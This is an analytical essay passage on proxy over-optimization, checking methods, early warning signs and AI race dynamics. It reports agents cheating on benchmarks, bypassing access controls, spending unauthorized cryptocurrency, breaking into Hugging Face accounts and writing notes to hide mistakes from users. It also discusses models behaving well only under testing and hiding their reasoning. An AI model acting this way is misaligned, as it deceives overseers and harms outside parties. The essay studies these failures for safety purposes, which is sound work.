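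People can trust a machine-checked proof without following it, provided they confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant and that the checking software is trustworthy. After that, it doesn't matter how strange the proof is or how hard the system searched for it. The limits on learning from comparisons don't apply because the checker doesn't have to generalize from examples.

Exact checks also help explain why developers can train reasoning models so far from their base models. The hybrid model in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment diverged from its base model by at least 170 nats per response. Under the formula e^K, with p = 1, supporting a budget of that size would take about 10⁷⁴ comparisons. Much of the divergence probably had nothing to do with the quality of the answers, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how little we can learn from a budget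 when a program can mark the answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar compared exact and learned checkers under best-of-N sampling. In a small test, they searched for a program that turned given inputs into the right outputs. The exact checker ran each program and counted the correct outputs. The learned checker was a simple statistical model that scored programs using only their length and which instructions they contained. At N = 2,048, the exact checker's picks produced 83 percent of the correct outputs, and the learned checker's picks produced 10 percent. The learned checker's picks were worse at N = 2,048 than at N = 512.

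The experiment's design exaggerates this contrast. The exact checker used the same score that defined success, so it could not fail, and the learned checker was deliberately shallow. In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, a similarly shallow checker levelled off instead of collapsing. A stronger learned checker kept improving up to the largest N tested, 4,096, although its picks scored only 59 percent as high as the exact checker's.

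A similar pattern appeared when language models judged Python code without running it. As N rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's share of the best possible score fell from 84 to 73 percent. A stronger judge's share fell from 86 to 82 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. This supports the hope that better AI judges can let checking keep up with optimization, at least when selection is this mild.

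A few exact checks can also keep a learned checker accurate. When Reddy M and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train code generation against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score rose while the share of tests the code passed fell by 90 percent. They then kept retraining the reward model on exact results for a 10 percent sample. The final code did six times as well on the tests as the code trained with the fixed model. It also did better than code from a version that used the same number of labels from a language-model judge.

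The choice of what to check also mattered. In the small test, 150 exact results for programs the learned checker picked were more useful than 1,500 for random programs. But this advantage disappeared on real Python code with a very weak checker, whose picks were too poor to be informative. A checker has to be reasonably good already before its picks are a useful guide to its mistakes.

Exact checkers have a different weakness, because they check only what somebody has written down. A program can pass every test and still do something its users didn't want, as the cheating programs in Google DeepMind's MONA experiments did. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a power grid is well run or a medical plan is kind. To check goals like these, people would have to state formally what they want, and that statement would be another proxy.

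### AI systems as checkers

If human judgement is the scarce resource, developers could use AI to do more of the checking and to improve checking methods. This already works well when a failure is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design training methods and data to reduce ten problems, each measured by public benchmarks. The problems included deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

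The agents' best methods greatly reduced these failures while mostly preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

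The human researchers had only one attempt to design their methods, so some of the agents' advantage may have come from repeated attempts. The result is still good evidence that AI can increase the amount of safety work as well as the need for it. More computing power lets developers run more agents, so work on measurable failures could grow along with capability. But the benchmarks are proxies, and an agent that optimizes against them selects for failures they miss. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models reduce this concern, but they can only detect failures that someone has thought to measure.

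Deciding what to measure takes judgement, and AI systems seem much worse at judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human expert.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. This suggests that rapid progress in mathematics and programming has not brought similar progress in predicting these experts' judgements.

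The test may also underestimate what AI can do. One reader of *TASTE* (2026), a forum post announcing the benchmark, calculated that the human experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and had no web search. The test also has no exact answers to compare against. Anthropic explains that the benchmark has to use human judgement as the truth, so the researchers looked for cases where people agreed. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

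Using AI to check systems beyond human ability is difficult because the only test of the checker is whether people agree with it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much of the work has no clear standard of success and is hard to supervise, so it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe.

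Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer catches a serious error 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, ten reviewers will all miss it about once in 10,000 times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten can miss it as often as one does, 40 percent of the time.

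## Whether the edge of the validated region can be noticed in time

People can't check everything a capable system might do, so they need to know when it is about to leave the region they have checked. A developer who keeps a system near its base policy has to decide how far to let it move, and one who widens the validated region step by step has to know when to pause. Both need a warning before the proxy fails, or at least before the failure does serious harm.

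### Possible warning signs

A reward model's confidence can be a badly misleading guide to where the validated region ends. Suppose a reward model learned from answers of 100 to 300 words that every extra 100 words is worth 1 point. It then predicts a 73 percent chance that people will prefer a 300-word answer to a 200-word answer. It predicts a 99.995 percent chance that they will prefer a 1,200-word answer to the same 200-word answer, so it is most confident where it has no data. SafeOpt avoids this problem, but only as long as its smoothness assumption holds.

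Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and watch for disagreement. If three models give an 800-word answer 9, 7 and 4 points, at least two of them must be wrong. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimization. But if all three models learned that longer is better, they may give the answer 9.1, 9.0 and 8.9 points, and their agreement will look like evidence that the scores are right.

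The most direct check is to have people judge fresh outputs and see whether their judgements start to diverge from the proxy. This works well for common failures. A sample of 300 outputs will almost certainly include some bad ones if 5 percent are bad, but it will include none 97 percent of the time if only one in 10,000 is bad.

Any of these signs can trigger early stopping, in which developers halt optimization once a measurement crosses some limit. Stopping slightly late does little harm if the true score declines slowly. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the true score peaks at 6.25 nats, and a developer who stops at 9 nats still keeps 96 percent of the gain. Early stopping is much less useful if the true score collapses suddenly.

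### Sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how true performance changes as systems become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations (traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid). They mainly measured capability by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

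Larger networks got a lower true reward under five of the nine proxies. Under four of these, the true reward fell sharply at a certain network size because the network switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged cars onto the highway by slightly slowing the traffic on it, but larger networks stopped the merging cars completely, which is the failure that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored political consequences, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. In the insulin simulation, the true reward fell more gradually, as larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but made treatment more expensive.

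The usual measurements would have given little warning. The proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated in most cases after full training. When the cars had finer control, the proxy score stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

Behaviour can change suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. Suppose a traffic controller has a skill level s between 0 and 10 and picks whichever action earns the higher proxy score. Letting cars merge earns 6 + 0.2s, while blocking the on-ramp earns 2 + s. At a skill of 4.9, the controller lets cars merge and scores 6.98. At 5.1, it blocks the ramp and scores 7.1. Its skill and proxy score have hardly changed, but the cars on the ramp now wait indefinitely.

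Pan and colleagues used small networks and tested sizes spread over a wide range, so some of the drops might look more gradual with more sizes in between. In the controller example, however, testing more skill levels would only locate the switch more precisely.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could identify problematic policies without access to the true reward. Each detector scored policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy with acceptable performance. The table shows how often two of the detectors scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Random scoring would do this 50 percent of the time.

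| Simulation and flaw in the proxy | Average difference in actions | Range of differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed used instead of commute time | 53% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45% | 88% |

Each detector was useful on some tasks but close to guessing on at least one other, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. The method itself also has a problem, since an improved policy can differ from the trusted one as much as a harmful policy does.

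### Why the true reward turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point geometrically. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and all possible policies together form a solid shape with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction, and policies further along it earn more of that reward. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how different the two are.

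Suppose you are walking across a field. The proxy is how far north you get, but the true goal is to get as far as possible in a direction 60 degrees east of north. Each metre you walk north gains half a metre toward the true goal. Then you reach a fence that runs north-west, which represents the limit of what any policy can do. Each metre along the fence still gains 0.71 metres north but loses 0.26 metres of true progress, because you are also going west. If the true direction had been only 30 degrees east of north, each metre along the fence would have gained 0.26 metres of true progress.

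Optimization hits one fence after another, and each one turns the path further from the proxy's direction. The proxy score therefore rises more and more slowly, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as their warning. Let θ be the largest angle by which the designers think the proxy could differ from the true reward. If the proxy is scaled so that moving straight in its direction gains 1 per unit of distance, the rule is to stop when

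proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ.

Along the fence, the gain is 0.71. A walker who allows for an error of 60 degrees should stop there, because 0.71 is less than sin 60°, which is 0.87. A walker who allows for only 30 degrees can keep going, because sin 30° is 0.5. The rule works because the true goal could lie up to θ away from the proxy on the side opposite the fence. The fence is 45 degrees from north, so following it could reduce true progress only if θ plus 45 degrees is more than 90.

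A developer can apply this rule without measuring the true reward. The researchers tested it in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated ones. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type. The loss is large because the rule must be safe for every true reward within the angle θ. If the true direction were 60 degrees *west* of north, following the fence would gain 0.97 metres for each metre walked, and a walker who stopped would miss that gain.

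If designers choose too small an angle θ, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. But an angle measured on a system's current options may not hold once the system gains new ones, because new actions add dimensions to the space. The rule is therefore better at limiting optimization over known options than at warning that the set of reachable options is growing.

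### Detecting unusual responses

Miao and colleagues look for warnings inside the reward model. Their reward model compresses each response into features that help predict human preferences and discards other information. Before reinforcement learning, they record these features for the starting model's responses, which form a cloud of points. During training, they measure how far new responses are from the centre of the cloud.

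The method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account the shape of the cloud of ordinary responses. If ordinary responses vary a lot in one feature and very little in another, a small change in the second can be more suspicious than a large change in the first. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1 percent of ordinary responses would be that far out. The warning signal is the share of outliers among the policy's responses, which should be around 1 percent for a policy that hasn't changed and rise as over-optimization sets in.

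In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained models stayed near the original cluster. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues also penalized distance from that cluster during training, which further improved the models' win rates as judged by GPT-4.

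This is better evidence for early warning than Pan and colleagues' detectors provide, because the same pattern appeared across many models and tasks. But GPT-4 also labeled the exploitative responses, so the tests covered only failures it could recognize. The compression could also discard information that matters later. For example, if none of the original comparisons depended on whether a cited source exists, an answer with an invented source might look ordinary.

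Using a detector in training creates another problem, because training then favors failures that the detector misses. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors will need to withstand this kind of pressure. A developer could keep one detector out of training and use it only to decide when to stop, but using its results to choose among many training runs would gradually bring back the same pressure.

### Whether capability grows smoothly

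*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, which it calls approximate continuity. If this holds, developers can prepare for the next few steps without having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, as long as the inputs grow quickly too.

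The company gives four reasons for it:

- Large jumps are historically rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Progress usually comes from many separate problems, and solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks.
- Scores on broad benchmarks have been fairly predictable. One study forecast them to within 20 percentage points when training compute increased tenfold, and another predicted average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point from models trained with a twentieth of the compute.
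- Abilities on narrow tasks do sometimes jump, but seldom by more than 50 points. Google DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90 percent, and its two examples involved roughly ten times as much compute or more.
- Specific arguments for a future jump seem weak to the company. It takes most seriously the possibility that better reasoning could unlock many abilities at once, but thresholds exist in other fields too, and jumps are still rare there.

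The forecasts are less precise than the word "predictable" suggests. With an error of 20 points, a model expected to score 50 percent could score 30 or 70. Google DeepMind also concedes that some sudden gains look smooth only under a measure that researchers chose afterwards, so that measure would not have helped anyone predict them.

The plan can tolerate some surprises, provided they are small, rare and narrow enough. A single step in which a model went from failing to reliably succeeding across many unrelated tasks would contradict the assumption. A new kind of AI could also contradict it, and so could a new prompting technique that suddenly made models already in public use much more capable. Fast progress alone would not contradict it. The best AI agents went from completing 2.5 percent of a set of freelance jobs to about a fifth of them in a year, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety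 org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026). That gain would count as a jump in Google DeepMind's sense only if it were out of proportion to the growth in inputs.

Even if the assumption is right, it is about what systems *can* do, and the controller example shows that what they *choose* to do can still change abruptly. Continuity does help in another way, because a system that has only just become able to carry out a harmful plan will probably do it badly. Its clumsy attempts should warn people before it makes competent ones, provided that they happen where people can see them.

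### Good behaviour in tests

A system that understands its overseers may have a reason, whatever its goals, to behave well while they can still correct it. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a con man who hopes to steal billions of dollars tomorrow. Asking him for five-dollar bills today is a poor test of his honesty, because he will hand them over as an honest person would.

The more likely a harmful system is to fail a test, the more reassuring a pass should be. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a system would do serious harm if it expected to get away with it. Suppose also that a safe system passes every test and that the tests are independent. The table gives the probability that the system is harmful after it passes them all.

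| Chance that a harmful system fails each test | After 100 tests | After 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 0.07 percent | Almost zero |
| 0.1 percent | 9.1 percent | 0.0005 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 10.0 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Zero | 10 percent | 10 percent |

A harmful system that ignores whether it is being tested might belong in the top row, where 100 tests are very informative, while one that recognizes every test belongs in the bottom row, where no number of tests helps. The argument doesn't show that a well-behaved system is probably harmful, because good behavior in tests never raises the developers' estimate that the system is harmful, though it may barely lower it.

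The argument is weaker for systems that are bad at recognizing tests. Behaving well in every test and badly only elsewhere is hard, and if systems develop this skill gradually, early ones should misbehave in some tests. Developers can look for this. But if they then train a system until it stops misbehaving in tests, the clean results could mean either that its goals have improved or that it has become more careful.

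More realistic tests would help. In the OpenAI post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that handwritten or artificial prompts can be unrepresentative or recognizable as tests, and they describe studying real conversations as a complement. Studying real conversations could reveal a lot about everyday behaviour, but it can't safely cover the most important case, in which a system has a real opportunity to do irreversible harm.

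Besides observing a model's behaviour, developers can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. That evidence could become less reliable. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning.

### How often current agents cheat

In 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results.

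| Model | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable systems exploit their proxies more often. The comparison doesn't isolate capability, because the companies also train their models differently, but it shows that a highly capable agent can have a low rate of ordinary cheating.

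The rate also depends heavily on the test. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 percent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model, and the next lowest was 39 percent. Neither test provides a universal measure of how often the model cheats, but both found very large differences between models.

Even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating. An agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan's target is "very close to 0%" because agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary day's work.

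These benchmarks provide much less evidence about rare, severe failures. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios. If one situation in 1,000 triggers a disaster, a random sample of 25 would include no such situation about 97.5 percent of the time. Rerunning the same scenarios would measure the cheating rate more precisely but wouldn't add the missing situation. CSIS also notes that short benchmarks can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions.

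A falling cheating rate is also ambiguous if models are getting better at hiding what they do. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this combination "scary". The low rates are still good news about the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan can detect, which would otherwise cause frequent trouble.

### Warnings that people missed

OpenAI's incident reports give some idea of whether developers notice problems in time. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases published that week all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

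One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Both had questioned in their chain of thought whether this was ethical or allowed. The evidence was in plain language, so the main difficulty was noticing it among a huge number of records.

Automated checking didn't solve this. An AI grader marked some of the hospital-data agent's responses correct and others incorrect, but didn't consistently flag how the agent got the data. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a grader misses cheating, the agent still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again.

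The most serious case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it happened during cybersecurity tests, when models with reduced safeguards gained internet access and broke into outside systems. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it weeks later.

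An independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by May 13, nearly two months before the July breach, and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers. Mint's *'Jailbreak-like...': AI's 'unexpected' behaviour mounts concerns* reports the researcher's view that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the two episodes were part of the same incident, but OpenAI has acknowledged that "some early signals" should have prompted an earlier response.

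The cases support the expectation that crude failures come before more capable ones, and they include early attempts at concealment. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions in their own notes to hide mistakes from users, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). People could read those notes, but any concealment that worked would not appear among these cases.

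Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks its agents completed. The cases also aren't a random sample, since OpenAI prioritizes those that reveal new mechanisms or challenge assumptions about safety. The cluster in May and June may partly reflect where the company has looked. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst who notes that the disclosure process is internal and voluntary.

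OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. These changes should shorten the delays. A delay of two or three months may be acceptable when an agent copies hospital statistics, because people can still investigate and retrain the agent, but that would be far too long for an action that nobody can undo.

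## Whether caution survives competition

A limit on optimization protects people only while someone maintains it. A user may raise the limit to get a slightly better result, and a developer may loosen it because customers are moving to a less restrained rival. A company or government may also give up restraint because it fears that whoever first builds a much stronger system will gain a permanent lead.

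### Turning up the setting

Even without a rival, the owner of a mild optimizer can be tempted to relax its limits. The system will often do a little better if allowed to optimize slightly harder, and each small relaxation adds only a little danger. The owner may discover where the serious danger begins only after passing that point.

Suppose the earlier quantilizer, with q = 0.01, causes disasters at the highest rate its guarantee allowed, one in 10,000 tasks. The owner halves q after every 100 tasks, which doubles the disaster rate each time. After four halvings, the rate is one in 625. After 100 tasks at this setting, and 500 in total, there is still a 73 percent chance that the owner has seen no disaster. After ten halvings, the rate is about one in ten.

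Gillen's proposal to derive q from evidence about the proxy may help a little, because an owner who changes q then has to override a calculation instead of an arbitrary number. But the owner can still get a lower q by being optimistic about the evidence. In the earlier example, claiming an average proxy error of 0.001 when it is actually 0.01 would lower the recommended q from 0.026 to 0.003 and raise the cap on harm almost ninefold.

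Developers can build the limit into the product so that users cannot change the setting. Developers then decide whether to relax the limit, and they have competitors to consider.

### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses its caution s between 0 and 1. For a conservative optimizer, more caution could mean a smaller divergence budget or more time spent checking new situations. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

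A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both are fully cautious, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its caution to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Both teams therefore have an incentive to be less cautious.

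The teams stop cutting caution when both reach 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would win 59.5 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. Going back up to 0.6 would also lower it, to 0.243. At this equilibrium the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had stayed fully cautious.

The general formula comes from balancing two effects of a small cut in caution, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally cautious rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

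s = µ/(e × n),

or at full caution if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because raw capability then matters more to the result and a team gains less by skimping on caution.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

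| Teams | µ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information about capability increases the risk of disaster because a team that knows it is weak cuts its caution to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.2 and e is 1, it sets its caution at 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 percent of the time.

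Adding competitors doesn't always raise the risk. If µ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model shows how sensible teams can reach an outcome none of them wants, but its percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that giving up caution always makes a team faster, that a single winner determines the whole outcome, and that each team chooses its level of caution once and can't respond to the others. Later models change these assumptions and get some different results.

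### When cutting corners can backfire

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams earn money from their products along the way. Unsafe teams work faster and save the cost of precautions, but with probability p they are found out, and then nobody uses their products that round.

Suppose two teams share a market worth 12 per round, precautions cost each safe team 1, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Two safe teams earn 5 each. If one of them turns unsafe, it takes 60 percent of the market, or 7.2, but earns nothing if it is found out. If the chance of being found out is p, the unsafe team earns 7.2 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 5 when p is above about 31 percent.

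If the rival is already unsafe, caution becomes the better choice at a lower detection rate, once p is above 17 percent. The safe team gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught, so it earns 3.8 + 7.2p on average, while joining the rival in being unsafe earns 6 × (1 − p). So with a detection rate above 31 percent, a team earns more per round by being safe, whatever its rival does. A large enough prize for finishing first could still outweigh that advantage.

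*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a number, θ, to describe how performance affects the cost of safety. If θ is 0.5, a system with 10 percent better performance is about 5 percent less safe for the same spending on safety. This is a "safety tax", which rises with θ. If θ were negative, better performance would make safety cheaper. Buyers may also insist on both safety and performance. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that drove very well on most days but crashed on the others.

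No single θ is likely to fit every kind of failure. Stopping a coding agent from faking its test results makes the agent more useful as well as safer, so a developer has a commercial reason to do it. But customers would not notice if the chance of a catastrophe fell from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

### When everyone shares the disaster

In the 2013 model, rivals can make a disaster more likely but cannot respond to each other's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

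In a simple case, two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with the threshold. Racing also carries a fixed annual risk of disaster. If that risk is above 5 percent, pacing is better for both firms because the risk outweighs the growth they give up. But this alone doesn't make pacing stable, since each firm would still like to get ahead of the other.

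Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, mutual pacing is stable and mutual racing is not. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety favours pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety progresses at close to the firms' top speed.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information made the race more dangerous, but teams there choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much to cut back on safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. AI companies train new models all the time, so the repeated version seems closer to their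 situation.

### One careful company among several

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a single careful lab could make. In the paper's model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

A lab considers whether one more month of delay would reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the month only has to reduce the cumulative hazard by r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percentage points. A lab that is racing N − 1 others requires a reduction of

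N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is N times larger than r because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three labs, it comes to 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5, so a racing lab demands about 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the industry would if it acted together.

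| Scenario | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's level | Differs between labs | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When one lab slows down, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power they use for capabilities, but only from 50 percent to 35 percent. Unilateral restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of what a common rule for all labs would.

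These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race as fast as the scenario assumes. The model therefore can't prove that competition is why labs move quickly. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab demands about seven times as much from a month of delay. The results also depend on safety research accumulating over time. If it didn't, even a common rule would not slow the labs.

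### How people behave when they fall behind

Models of this kind assume that teams calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in a simple race to see what they would do. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

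The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high.

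Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, as in the paper's title, but this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only some analyses. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the worst AI disasters would hurt everyone. Still, the copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, in which restraint lasts as long as people expect it from each other.

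### Fear of a decisive lead

A company that loses customers can usually recover with a better product. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent military dominance by building the first superintelligence has an enmity (e) close to 1, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. When µ is 1, two teams that know nothing about each other's capability have no reason to cut corners on safety if e is 0.5, but they run a 50 percent risk of disaster if e is 1.

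*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they think the alternative is falling behind. Better products or stricter customers would do little to reduce this pressure, because a government in that position isn't trying to please a market.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that a country makes itself safer by racing without safeguards. It traces this idea to statements by US Vice President JD Vance and by Google, and to a think-tank report arguing that the first country to lead in AI gains compounding advantages. It objects that an uncontrolled system also threatens the country that built it. This objection is strong if the danger is a loss of control, but less persuasive to someone who thinks that danger is small and a rival's lead is nearly certain to be harmful.

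The US government has mostly favoured speed. Its 2025 AI Action Plan set out how the country should win the "AI race", as Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* describes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow frontier AI development so safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, President Trump backed continued development, arguing that the US can't let China take the lead.

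### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written competition into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards the company requires as its models reach dangerous levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. To do this, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

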